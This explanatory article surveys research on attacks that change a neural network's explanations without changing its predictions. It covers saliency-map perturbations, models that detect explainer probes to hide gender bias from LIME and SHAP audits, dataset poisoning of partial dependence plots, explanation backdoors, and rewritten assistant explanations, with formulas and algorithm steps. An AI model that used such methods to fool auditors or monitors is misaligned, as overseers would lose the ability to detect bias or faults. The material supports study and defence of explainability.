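# Attacks that change a neural network's explanations but not its predictions

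## What these attacks change and what they leave alone

An attack on an explanation changes a machine-learning model's apparent reasons for a prediction without changing the prediction itself. Neural networks and other complex models combine too many parameters for anyone to understand their reasons by inspection, so developers, auditors and scientists use explainers, procedures that take a model and data and return an explanation of the model's predictions. Most explainers return an attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. For an image, software usually draws the attribution as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. Another common form of explanation is the partial dependence plot, a curve of the model's average prediction as one feature varies. People use explanations to look for discrimination, find faults in a model and support scientific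 claims, all of which assume that the explanation reflects how the model works.

That assumption can fail in credit scoring. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used the German Credit dataset, which describes about 1,000 loan applicants and labels each as a good or a bad customer. They built a model that judged real applicants by gender alone. The model also included a detector for the artificial inputs that explainers use to probe a model, and when it detected one, it switched to a rule based only on the loan rate as a percentage of income. They then ran the popular explainers LIME and SHAP on applicants outside the training set. The loan rate replaced gender as the most important feature for 91% of these applicants under LIME, and gender lost first place for 85% under SHAP. An auditor checking why an applicant was rejected would usually have found an ordinary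 financial reason, even though the decision was based on gender.

The model built to fool LIME gave every held-out applicant the same decision as the plain gender rule, but the model built to fool SHAP did so for only 80% of them. Its detector misclassified some real applicants as an explainer's probes, so the model used the loan rate to decide their cases.

### The explanation as a function

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, survey more than 50 papers and treat an explanation as the output of a function $g$ that takes a model and data. They write $g(f, x)$ for a local explanation, which concerns the prediction for one input $x$, and $g(f, X)$ for a global explanation, which concerns the model's behaviour over a dataset $X$. Many local explainers also compare $x$ with a dataset of other cases, so the full form is

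$$g(f, x, X),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the explained input and $X$ the reference data, meaning the dataset that the explainer averages over or compares with. A tilde marks whatever the attacker has altered.

An attacker can target any of the arguments. Input perturbation replaces $x$ with a slightly different $\tilde{x}$ and leaves the model unchanged. Model manipulation replaces $f$ with an $\tilde{f}$ that has other weights or another structure but behaves the same on real data. Reference-data poisoning replaces $X$ with $\tilde{X}$, either by editing rows or by choosing which rows to include. Training-data poisoning changes $f$ indirectly. The attacker alters the training data, and training on it produces $\tilde{f}$.

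Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists ten types of attack in symbols of this kind. Eight of them either keep the predictions or place no condition on them:

| Name in the survey | What the attacker changes | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The explained input $x$ | $f(\tilde{x}) \approx f(x)$ |
| Model manipulation | The weights of $f$ | $\tilde{f}(x) \approx f(x)$ for every $x$ in the dataset |
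| Adversarial model (vs. local explanation) | The whole model $f$ | $\tilde{f}(x) \approx f(x)$ for every $x$ in the dataset; the explanation need differ only for some $x$ |
| Adversarial model (vs. fairness metric) | The whole model $f$ | $\tilde{f}(x) \approx f(x)$ for every $x$ in the dataset; a measure of how equally the model treats groups changes in place of an explanation |
| Data poisoning (e.g. biased sampling) | The reference data $X$ | None needed, since $f$ stays the same |
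| Data poisoning in training | The training data, and through them $f$ | None |
| Backdoor (fooling) | The training data, and later the input | $\tilde{f}(\tilde{x}) \approx \tilde{f}(x)$ |
| Trust manipulation | The explainer $g$ | The new explanation still approximates $f$ |

The survey's entry for poisoning in training requires only that the explanation change, so an attack can fit the definition and still ruin the model's predictions. To count as prediction-preserving, an attack must also meet a condition that the survey's formula leaves out.

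Baniecki and Biecek also record what each published attack altered. Of the 23 attacks on explanations in their list, nine perturb the explained input, four poison the data that the explainer uses, six change the model, three change both model and data, and one changes the explanation itself. Work up to 2023 thus leaned towards altering inputs, and most of it dealt with images.

In trust manipulation, the attacker replaces the explainer or its output rather than changing any of the three arguments of $g$. Language models have given attackers more ways to do this. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a financial assistant in which software between the model and the web page can rewrite the text of an explanation but cannot change the model's scores. Such an attack needs no weakness in any explainer, because the user never receives what the explainer produced. It targets the reader's judgement,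 whereas in the technical attacks through $f$, $x$ and $X$ the auditor runs a genuine explainer correctly and still gets a misleading answer.

### The explainers and what they query

An explanation depends only on the model's behavior at the points where the explainer evaluates it, so an attacker can tell from the explainer's formula which values to control. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the main attribution formulas in one notation. Let $x$ be an input with $d$ features, and let $f(x)$ be a single number, which for a classifier is usually the score of one class.

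The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the score rises as feature $i$ increases by a tiny amount. It queries the model's derivative at $x$ and nowhere else, which takes one backward pass through the network. An attacker can differentiate this quantity again to learn how the map responds to a changed pixel, usually after substituting the smooth softplus function for the network's kinked ReLU units. The gradient has a known blind spot even without an attacker: where the score has levelled off, a feature that matters a great deal can receive a value near zero.

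Gradient times input multiplies the same derivative by the feature's value,

$$g_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and makes the same single query. Its scores add up to the prediction only if the model is linear.

Integrated gradients repairs the sum by measuring change from a baseline $b$, such as a black image:

$$g_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

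In practice, this explainer evaluates the gradient at between 20 and 300 points along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to $x$. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The baseline serves as reference data with a single row.

Grad-CAM serves convolutional networks, the standard older design for images. Such a network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter $k$ in the last of these layers yields a coarse grid of activations $A^k$. Grad-CAM computes

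$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of grid positions and ReLU sets negative values to zero. It queries the activations of that one layer and the gradient of the class score with respect to them. Software then enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the whole score $f(x)$ at the output and hands it back one layer at a time. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

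$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij},$$

with $a_i$ the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight between the two. LRP reads the weights and activations of every layer. For that reason two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different LRP maps, unless one keeps to the standard rules on particular architectures. The plain gradient and integrated gradients do not have this property, since they depend only on the function that the network computes.

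LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots need no access to a model's interior. They feed it inputs and watch what comes out.

LIME generates many altered copies $z$ of the explained input, queries the model on each, and fits a simple model $h$ to the answers:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_h \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - h(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(h).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies close to $x$, and the penalty $\Omega(h)$, which can be the number of non-zero coefficients in $h$, keeps $h$ simple. The coefficients of the fitted $h$ are the attribution. LIME alters features without preserving how they occur together, so many of its copies are off-distribution queries, which are artificial inputs unlike any real case.

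SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are features, and the payoff $v(S)$ of a set of features $S$ is the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the other features take theirs from rows of the reference data. With two features, the first receives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

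The first bracket is what feature 1 contributes when it is added before feature 2, and the second is what it contributes when added after. With more features, the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. The scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average prediction on the reference data. An exact calculation needs all $2^d$ sets of features, which is rarely feasible with more than about 20 features, so the common version, KernelSHAP, samples sets and estimates the values by weighted linear regression. SHAP queries the model on hybrid inputs, which take some values from the explained case and the rest from a reference row.

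Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the prediction is 1, to show how much the choice of reference matters. The example also shows how two of the attacks work. If the only reference row is $(0, 0)$, SHAP gives each feature ½, because changing either feature alone from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0. If the only row is $(1, 0)$, the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, since only the second differs from the reference. With both rows in equal numbers, the scores are ¼ and ¾. Whoever chooses the mixture of rows can therefore set the first feature's score anywhere from 0 to ½ without changing the model or the input.

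Suppose next that the two features are equal in every real case. A developer could then replace the model with $\tilde{f}(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$, which gives the same predictions on all real data. Against the reference row $(0, 0)$, SHAP now assigns 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. The two models differ only on hybrids such as $(1, 0)$, which never occur in real data, but SHAP uses the predictions on those hybrids to divide credit between the features.

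The partial dependence plot shares this reliance on hybrids but drops the explained input, since it is a global explanation of the form $g(f, X)$. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, define partial dependence on feature $c$ at the value $z$ as the expected prediction when $c$ equals $z$ and the other features vary as they do in the data. The estimator replaces the expectation with an average over the $N$ rows of a dataset:

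$$\widehat{PD}_c(X, z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N f\big(X_i^{c|=z}\big),$$

where $X_i^{c|=z}$ is row $i$ with the value $z$ written over feature $c$. To plot the effect of age, the explainer sets every patient's age to 30 and averages the predictions, then does the same for 31, and so on. A plot with 100 points on a dataset of 1,000 rows therefore rests on 100,000 predictions, many of them for patients whose age does not fit the rest of their record.

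Explainers also disagree when nobody has tampered with anything. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A surprising explanation, or a conflict between two explainers, is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

### Four meanings of an unchanged prediction

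Papers on these attacks use at least four standards for counting a prediction as unchanged, and a result that holds under one may not hold under another.

The loosest standard for an unchanged prediction on a single input is that the predicted class stays the same. Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou with the first attack on explainers, which required that the predicted class stay the same and that no pixel change by more than a set amount. A classifier's confidence in "dog" could drop from 95% to 51% and still meet the same-class standard, although anyone who sees the confidence would notice.

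A stricter standard requires the probabilities to stay nearly the same, $f(\tilde{x}) \approx f(x)$. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) aimed to keep the predicted class unchanged. They report that the probabilities also stayed nearly the same while the explanations changed dramatically, for two image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The sign $\approx$ has no fixed tolerance, so a claim of this kind means little unless the paper states how large a shift is allowed.

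A manipulated model is usually expected to match the original's accuracy on a test set, but this still allows individual predictions to change. Two models that each classify 90% of cases correctly into one of two classes can give opposite predictions for as many as 20% of them, if they err on different cases. Baniecki and Biecek's formula for model manipulation requires similar outputs on every input in the dataset, but their text refers to the model's predictive performance. Slack and colleagues report how often the old and new models agree, which is more informative than accuracy and reveals the changed decisions in the German Credit experiment. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an attack on partial dependence plots that changes the model and is designed to keep as many of the original predictions as possible, without guaranteeing that all are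 kept.

The strictest standard is that the attacker never changes the model. Reference-data poisoning meets this standard, so every prediction stays the same and no test of the model can reveal the attack. Any trace is in the dataset. Input perturbation also leaves the model unchanged, but the explanation is then for the prediction on $\tilde{x}$, which can differ from the prediction on $x$, so the attacker still has to meet one of the standards for a single input.

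### The attackers

The attacker with the least control submits inputs to a model that others run. This attacker can change only $x$, and has to keep the change small enough to escape notice. Many published methods assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, because they use gradients to choose which pixels to alter. Pesce and colleagues drop that assumption. Their attacker sees only the predictions and explanations that the system returns, and alters the image in a single step. The target is whoever reads the explanation of that input, such as a doctor checking a diagnosis or a security analyst checking a file. These attacks matter especially to security analysts because, as Noppel and Wressnegger note in *SoK*, people increasingly expect that explanations can uncover attacks on learning systems, and an attacker who controls the explanation defeats that use of it.

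The developer of the model is in a much stronger position, able to see all of $f$ and often to control $X$. Slack and colleagues describe a firm or agency that wants to deploy a biased classifier for parole, bail or credit. Regulators and customers may query the model and run explainers on it, and they are unlikely to approve it if they detect the bias. The developer has a sample of the kind of data the model will receive in use, which is enough to train a detector for artificial inputs. This attacker wants to keep the predictions unchanged, because the aim is to protect the biased decisions.

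Baniecki and colleagues consider a developer who leaves the model alone and gives the auditor a poisoned dataset. Their critical assumption is that the attacker can modify this dataset at will. That is plausible when only the audited firm holds suitable records, but much less so when the auditor can collect data independently. They also note that researchers could use the same method to support a misleading account of some phenomenon. This would deceive reviewers or readers, and there may be nothing wrong with the model. Baniecki and Biecek call it "XAI-washing" (XAI stands for explainable AI) when firms satisfy a legal requirement with explanations that are not authentic.

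A supplier of training data or pretrained weights acts earlier and deceives more people, including the developer. Few teams train everything themselves, and a team that downloads a network or outsources its training has few ways to find out what else the network has learned. The supplier can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrates backdoors that force a chosen explanation when the trigger appears, so that an analyst investigates features the attacker picked. The supplier usually does not know which inputs the finished system will receive. To use the backdoor, the supplier or an accomplice must later get the trigger into an input, which requires the submitter's access as well.

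The reverse attack changes the prediction and keeps the explanation. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered a heart recording so that a classifier's output switched from normal to abnormal while the explanation concentrated on a region they had chosen beforehand. This attack aims to make a wrong prediction look well founded, whereas a prediction-preserving attack falsifies the explanation of a prediction that the attacker is willing to leave unchanged.

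## Perturbing the input to redirect a saliency map

An attacker who can only submit inputs can still move an image's saliency map by changing the image slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if someone can change the image so that it looks the same to a person and keeps its predicted label but gets a substantially different explanation. They give the example of a network that classifies a pathology image as malignant. A doctor may use the area that the saliency map highlights to decide where to take a biopsy, so an attacker who moves that area can misdirect the biopsy even though the diagnosis is right.

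### The iterative attack

Ghorbani and colleagues first scale every map so that its values are positive and add up to one. For the plain gradient, pixel $j$ receives

$$g_j(x) = \frac{\left|\partial f(x)/\partial x_j\right|}{\sum_i \left|\partial f(x)/\partial x_i\right|},$$

where $f(x)$ is the score of the predicted class before the network turns its scores into probabilities. The model stays fixed in these attacks, so $g(x)$ is short for $g(f, x)$. Without the scaling, an attacker could claim success by making the whole map fainter, which would leave the order of the pixels as it was.

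The attacker then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted label.}$$

$D$ measures how far the explanation has moved, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, which may not exceed the limit $\epsilon$. There are three versions of $D$, depending on what the attacker wants to do to the map:

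| Version | Quantity to maximise | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | $-\sum_{i \in B} g_i(\tilde{x})$, where $B$ holds the $k$ highest-ranked pixels of the original map | Lowers the pixels that mattered most |
| Centre of mass | The distance between $C(\tilde{x})$ and $C(x)$, where $C$ is the average pixel position weighted by attribution | Shifts the bright area as far as possible |
| Target region | $\sum_{i \in A} g_i(\tilde{x})$, where $A$ is a region that the attacker picks | Gathers attribution in that region |

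The algorithm increases $D$ in small steps. At step $p$ it computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x, x^{p-1})\big).$$

If a pixel moves more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the algorithm clips it back to the limit. After the last step, it discards every intermediate image whose predicted label differs from the original label and returns the remaining image with the largest $D$. The algorithm doesn't use the label when computing the gradient, so the search does nothing to avoid changing the class. The attack therefore works only if at least one image with a large $D$ keeps its original label.

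In their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues used 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and a pretrained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that traces how each unit's activation differs from its activation on a reference input. Each attack ran for 300 steps of size 0.5, so a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches a limit of 8 after 16 steps. That limit is about 3% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255. As a baseline, they randomly added or subtracted $\epsilon$ at every pixel.

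Even with random noise at a limit of 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three explainers. But the general shape of the maps hardly changed, so a low overlap of top pixels does not by itself show that an attack would mislead anyone. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks lowered both this overlap and the rank correlation, a measure of how well two orderings agree, much more than noise did. The two attacks scored about the same on both measures, but the centre-of-mass attack changed the maps more visibly. No image's predicted label changed, and the network's confidence did not change significantly.

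Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three explainers to attack. CIFAR-10 images were also harder to attack than ImageNet images. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 images having fewer pixels.

Results for the target-region attack are individual examples rather than averages, because each image needs its own target region. In one example, the network still classified a picture as a trailer truck, but the maps from all three explainers shifted to a cloud above the truck. These examples show that an attacker can redirect a map to a chosen region, but not how often the attack succeeds.

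The paper also attacks influence functions, which explain a prediction by pointing to training examples instead of pixels. The influence of a training example $z_i$ on a test image $z$ is

$$I(z_i, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z_i),$$

where $L$ is the model's loss, $\theta$ its weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It estimates how the loss on the test image would respond if the training example counted for more. Only the factor $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ depends on the test image, and a linear approximation gives the best perturbation in a single step. To push down the three most influential training images $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$, the attacker uses

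$$\delta = -\epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_{i=1}^{3} I(z_{(i)}, z)\Big).$$

Ghorbani and colleagues tried this on an Inception network after retraining its last layer on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. The network reached 97.5% validation accuracy. They attacked 200 test images with a perturbation limit of 8. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of a similar size lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8. In one example, the attack increased the network's confidence that a picture showed a sunflower but changed the training images offered as the explanation from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

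Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the explainers are broken, because the gradient at the altered image correctly measures the network's sensitivity there. The two maps differ because that sensitivity changes greatly between two nearly identical inputs. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not help a doctor, who reads the map as information about the tissue, not about one exact array of pixel values.

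### Reproducing a chosen map

The target-region attack controls where attribution is concentrated but not how the rest of the map looks. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made the explanation match an arbitrary target map in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. In their opening example, the saliency map of an ordinary photograph shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

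Their attacker starts from the original image and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|g(\tilde{x}) - t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $t$ is the target map and $f(x)$ now stands for the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second holds the outputs where they were, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The attack therefore aims at nearly equal probabilities, not just the same label. The loss has no term for the size of the change to the image. After each step the attacker only resets pixel values that have left the valid range, and Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the images still looked alike.

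Gradient descent on this loss works poorly when the network uses ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear piece. If the explainer is the plain gradient, the saliency map is also constant within each piece and changes only in jumps at the boundaries, where its derivative does not exist. The derivative of the loss's first term contains the network's second derivative, which is zero within each piece, so it gives the optimiser no direction in which to change the image.

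The remedy is to run the attack on a copy of the network in which the softplus function replaces every ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU. It exceeds ReLU by at most $(\log 2)/\beta$, which is about 0.07 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.007 for $\beta = 100$. Its second derivative is positive everywhere, so the attacker can follow the gradient. The attacker then feeds the finished image to the original ReLU network, which is similar enough to the softplus network that the manipulated map appears there too. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during most runs, which gave slightly better results but was not essential. Ghorbani and colleagues had used the same substitution. A much lower $\beta$, around 1, also provides a defence because it limits how quickly the map can change.

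Dombrowski and colleagues tested six explainers on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before passing the signal back. For each explainer, they attacked 100 random images, each time using the explanation map of another random image as the target. The attack ran for 500 steps per image on integrated gradients and 1,500 on the other explainers.

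The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six explainers, while the images stayed very similar to the originals. No image's predicted class changed. The median change in the network's output, measured as the length of the difference between the two vectors of class probabilities, was on the order of $10^{-3}$ for every explainer. Attacks on the plain gradient, using up to 4,000 steps per image, gave comparable results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, so the weakness is not specific to one network design.

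An attacker can sometimes specify just a target region instead of a complete target map. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes a focus-shifting attack by Huang and colleagues (2023) that redirects saliency to a region the attacker chooses and preserves the prediction. It also describes a method by Ajalloeian and colleagues (2023) that achieves a similar effect with sparse changes to the input.

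### Attacks without the model's weights

The owner of a commercial system would normally keep the network's weights private. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) attacked networks without access to the weights, using an algorithm called AttaXAI. For each image the attacker submits, the system returns the output for every class and the explanation map. Kuppa and Le-Khac had already designed an attack for tabular data that didn't need access to a model's internals, and Vitrack Tamam and colleagues describe theirs as the first for image classifiers.

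AttaXAI minimises essentially the same two-part loss as Dombrowski and colleagues, but it estimates the direction of descent by trial and error. The method belongs to a family known as evolution strategies. In each round the algorithm draws a population of $\lambda$ slightly different images $z_k$ from a normal distribution centred on the current image $\tilde{x}$, submits all of them, and computes the loss $\mathcal{L}(z_k)$ for each. From these values it estimates the gradient of the average loss:

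$$\nabla_{\tilde{x}} J \approx \frac{1}{\lambda \sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} \mathcal{L}(z_k)\,(z_k - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the distribution. The centre then moves in the direction that lowers the loss, the algorithm adjusts the spread in the same way, and the next round begins. AttaXAI never differentiates the explainer, so the zero second derivative of ReLU is no obstacle and the attacker has no need of a softplus copy.

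Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with two networks for each. They ran it on 100 random pairs of images for each combination of network, dataset and explainer, using up to 50,000 queries per image. The predicted label stayed the same for every attacked image. In many runs, the distance to the target map stopped falling after about 25,000 queries.

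The later queries also made the alteration to the image more visible. On ImageNet with VGG-16, increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 50,000 reduced the average error between the attacked map and its target by about a third, from $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ to $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$, but more than tripled the measured difference between the attacked image and the original, from 0.010 to 0.033. The difference could grow because the loss does not penalise changes to the image.

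The errors are hard to interpret. If the values of a map with 224 by 224 pixels add up to one, the average pixel has a value of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the square of that is about $4 \times 10^{-10}$. A mean squared error of $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ would be about twice that, which is large relative to the map's values. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance did not always make an attack more convincing.

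The results do not reliably rank explainers by how hard they are to manipulate. The plain gradient was the easiest to manipulate on every network. Guided backpropagation was the hardest on VGG-16 and MobileNet. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, its error was about ten times that of the other explainers. But on the Inception network, guided backpropagation was as easy to manipulate as the gradient.

A system that limits or monitors queries could stop an attacker who needs tens of thousands of them. The eXIAA attack of Pesce and colleagues avoids this search and alters the image once, using features from another image:

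1. The attacker submits the original image and notes the runner-up class, which is the class with the second-highest probability. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
2. From a collection of cat pictures, the attacker picks the one that the model classifies as a cat with the most confidence, and obtains its explanation from the system.
3. The attacker keeps only the parts of the cat picture with the highest positive attributions and blends them faintly into the dog picture at the same positions, with a weight between 3% and 15%.

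The attacker needs one explanation and the predictions for the candidate pictures, but no feedback on the altered image. With so little information, the attacker can disturb the explanation but cannot choose what replaces it.

Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18 and on ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They measured the change in an explanation by adding up the absolute differences over all pixels and dividing by the total of the original map, so the figure can exceed 100%. For comparison, they added random noise of matching strength. These are their results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several reference inputs:

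| Network | Blending weight | Share of positive features injected | Change in explanation: attack / noise | Change in confidence (points): attack / noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3% | 1% | 11.5% / 15.1% | 0.33 / 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 3% | 10% | 37.6% / 35.4% | 1.06 / 0.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 80% | 110.6% / 96.4% | 16.76 / 6.92 |
| ViT-B16 | 3% | 1% | 25.9% / 11.0% | 0.34 / 0.06 |
| ViT-B16 | 3% | 10% | 71.9% / 31.5% | 1.08 / 0.18 |
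| ViT-B16 | 15% | 80% | 188.8% / 122.0% | 12.97 / 2.74 |

On ResNet-18, any disturbance would produce much of the effect, and with very few injected features plain noise works better than the attack. The evidence for the method is stronger on the transformer, where a faint injection changes explanations more than twice as much as noise does. Prediction confidence stays nearly the same only at the gentle settings, and it moves by 13 to 17 percentage points at the strongest.

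### Text, vision-language models and audio

An attacker cannot change a word by 3%, as they can a pixel. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) adapts the idea to text with ExplainFooler, an algorithm that searches for small word swaps that change the attributions as much as possible. Constraints on meaning keep the altered text close to the original. The limit on the change is harder to state than for an image, because a swap that leaves the prediction unchanged may still alter the sentence's meaning.

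Some attribution methods for large language models also make small changes to the input, but do so to compute the explanation. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add bounded noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words of a prompt and measure how much the model's prediction changes. They report that, across six language models and three tasks, the resulting attributions were more faithful to the models' behaviour than those from existing methods. They also used a second model to judge whether the highest-scoring words were enough to recover the answer. Good results on both tests do not rule out misleading attributions for a prompt that an attacker has carefully reworded.

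Babadi and Karimipour attacked CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the text closest to it. A heatmap can explain a prediction by showing how similar each patch of the image is to a text such as "bench". Their attack, X-Shift, makes selected patches more similar to another text, such as "ground", while a separate term in the loss keeps the image as a whole closest to "bench". It uses signed gradient steps, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, and changes only a limited number of pixels. Babadi and Karimipour call the attack grey-box and stress that it does not modify the model, but the attacker still needs gradients through the model. These are easy to compute for CLIP because its weights are public.

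The measure of success was the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, defined as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. A value of 1 means that the set of top patches did not change. Across three versions of CLIP, the overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, from 0.56 to 0.61 on COCO, and from 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. At an overlap of 0.45, roughly 60% of the top patches stayed the same, and on Flickr30k 84% to 93% did. On average, the attack changed only part of the explanation, although the example images show striking shifts.

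The evidence that the predictions stayed the same is also weaker than it looks. Babadi and Karimipour report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004. But in their comparison, ordinary adversarial attacks changed the predicted class while moving the probabilities by as little as 0.0014, so a small shift does not rule out a change of class. The direct evidence is two COCO examples from the same comparison, where X-Shift kept the label while changing pixels by at most 4/255. The ordinary attacks, with changes of up to 128/255, moved the heatmaps further but also changed the label. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* presents another attack that does both, making a vision transformer misclassify an image while corrupting its attention map.

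Babadi and Karimipour removed parts of the loss to see what each part does, and the results of this ablation raise a further doubt. The top patches moved the most without the explanation term, with an overlap of 0.72 against 0.79 for the full loss, yet Babadi and Karimipour conclude that this term drives the shift. Removing the term did make the heatmaps slightly less similar to the target text, at 0.236 against 0.241.

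For sound, the attacker has to hide the change from the ear. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked detectors of AI-generated songs, whose explanations show which times and frequencies in a recording gave it away. They relied on masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds around it inaudible. From the clean recording they computed a threshold for each frequency, below which listeners should not hear added noise. Their loss pushes the new attribution map away from the original and penalises any noise above the threshold:

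$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{audibility}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 20\log_{10}|\mathcal{F}(\delta)| - T(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}(\delta)$ is the frequency spectrum of the added noise and $T(x)$ is the threshold in decibels. A third term penalises a change of prediction.

Kitłowski and colleagues tested the masking attack on 100 recordings with three detectors and two explainers, Grad-CAM and LRP. They compared it with an attack that had no model of hearing and with a version of X-Shift adapted to sound. On PESQ, a software measure of sound quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5, the median recording scored between 3.77 and 4.43 after the masking attack and between 2.76 and 2.84 after the attack with no model of hearing. The advantage over X-Shift was less consistent. On SpecTTTra, a detector designed to track long stretches of music, X-Shift did better on three of the six quality measures.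 All six are computer estimates, and PESQ was developed for telephone speech, so a listening test would be stronger evidence that people cannot hear the change.

Kitłowski and colleagues ranked the nine combinations of detector and attack from the easiest explanations to manipulate to the hardest. The mean rank was 3.0 for the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, 4.2 for the convolutional network VGGish, and 7.8 for SpecTTTra, which was the most resistant. These ranks don't measure how far any saliency map moved. Dense rock and electronic recordings were easier to attack than classical and acoustic pieces with silences, probably because dense music masks more noise.

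### Access and transfer between explainers

The published attacks differ in what the attacker must have, how much of the explanation the attacker can dictate, and how well the prediction survives:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Control over the explanation | What happened to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | The model's weights | Disturb it, or gather attribution in a region | Same label, similar confidence |
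| Dombrowski and colleagues | The model's weights | Dictate the whole map | Same label, nearly equal outputs for all classes |
| Vitrack Tamam and colleagues | All class outputs and a map for each of up to 50,000 queries | Dictate the whole map | Same label, nearly equal outputs for all classes |
| Pesce and colleagues | Predictions, an explanation and pictures of the runner-up class | Disturb it | Confidence shifts of under 1 to about 17 points |
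| Babadi and Karimipour | Gradients through the model | Pull it towards a chosen text | Same label in the two examples compared |
| Kitłowski and colleagues | Gradients through the model | Disturb it | Same label required |

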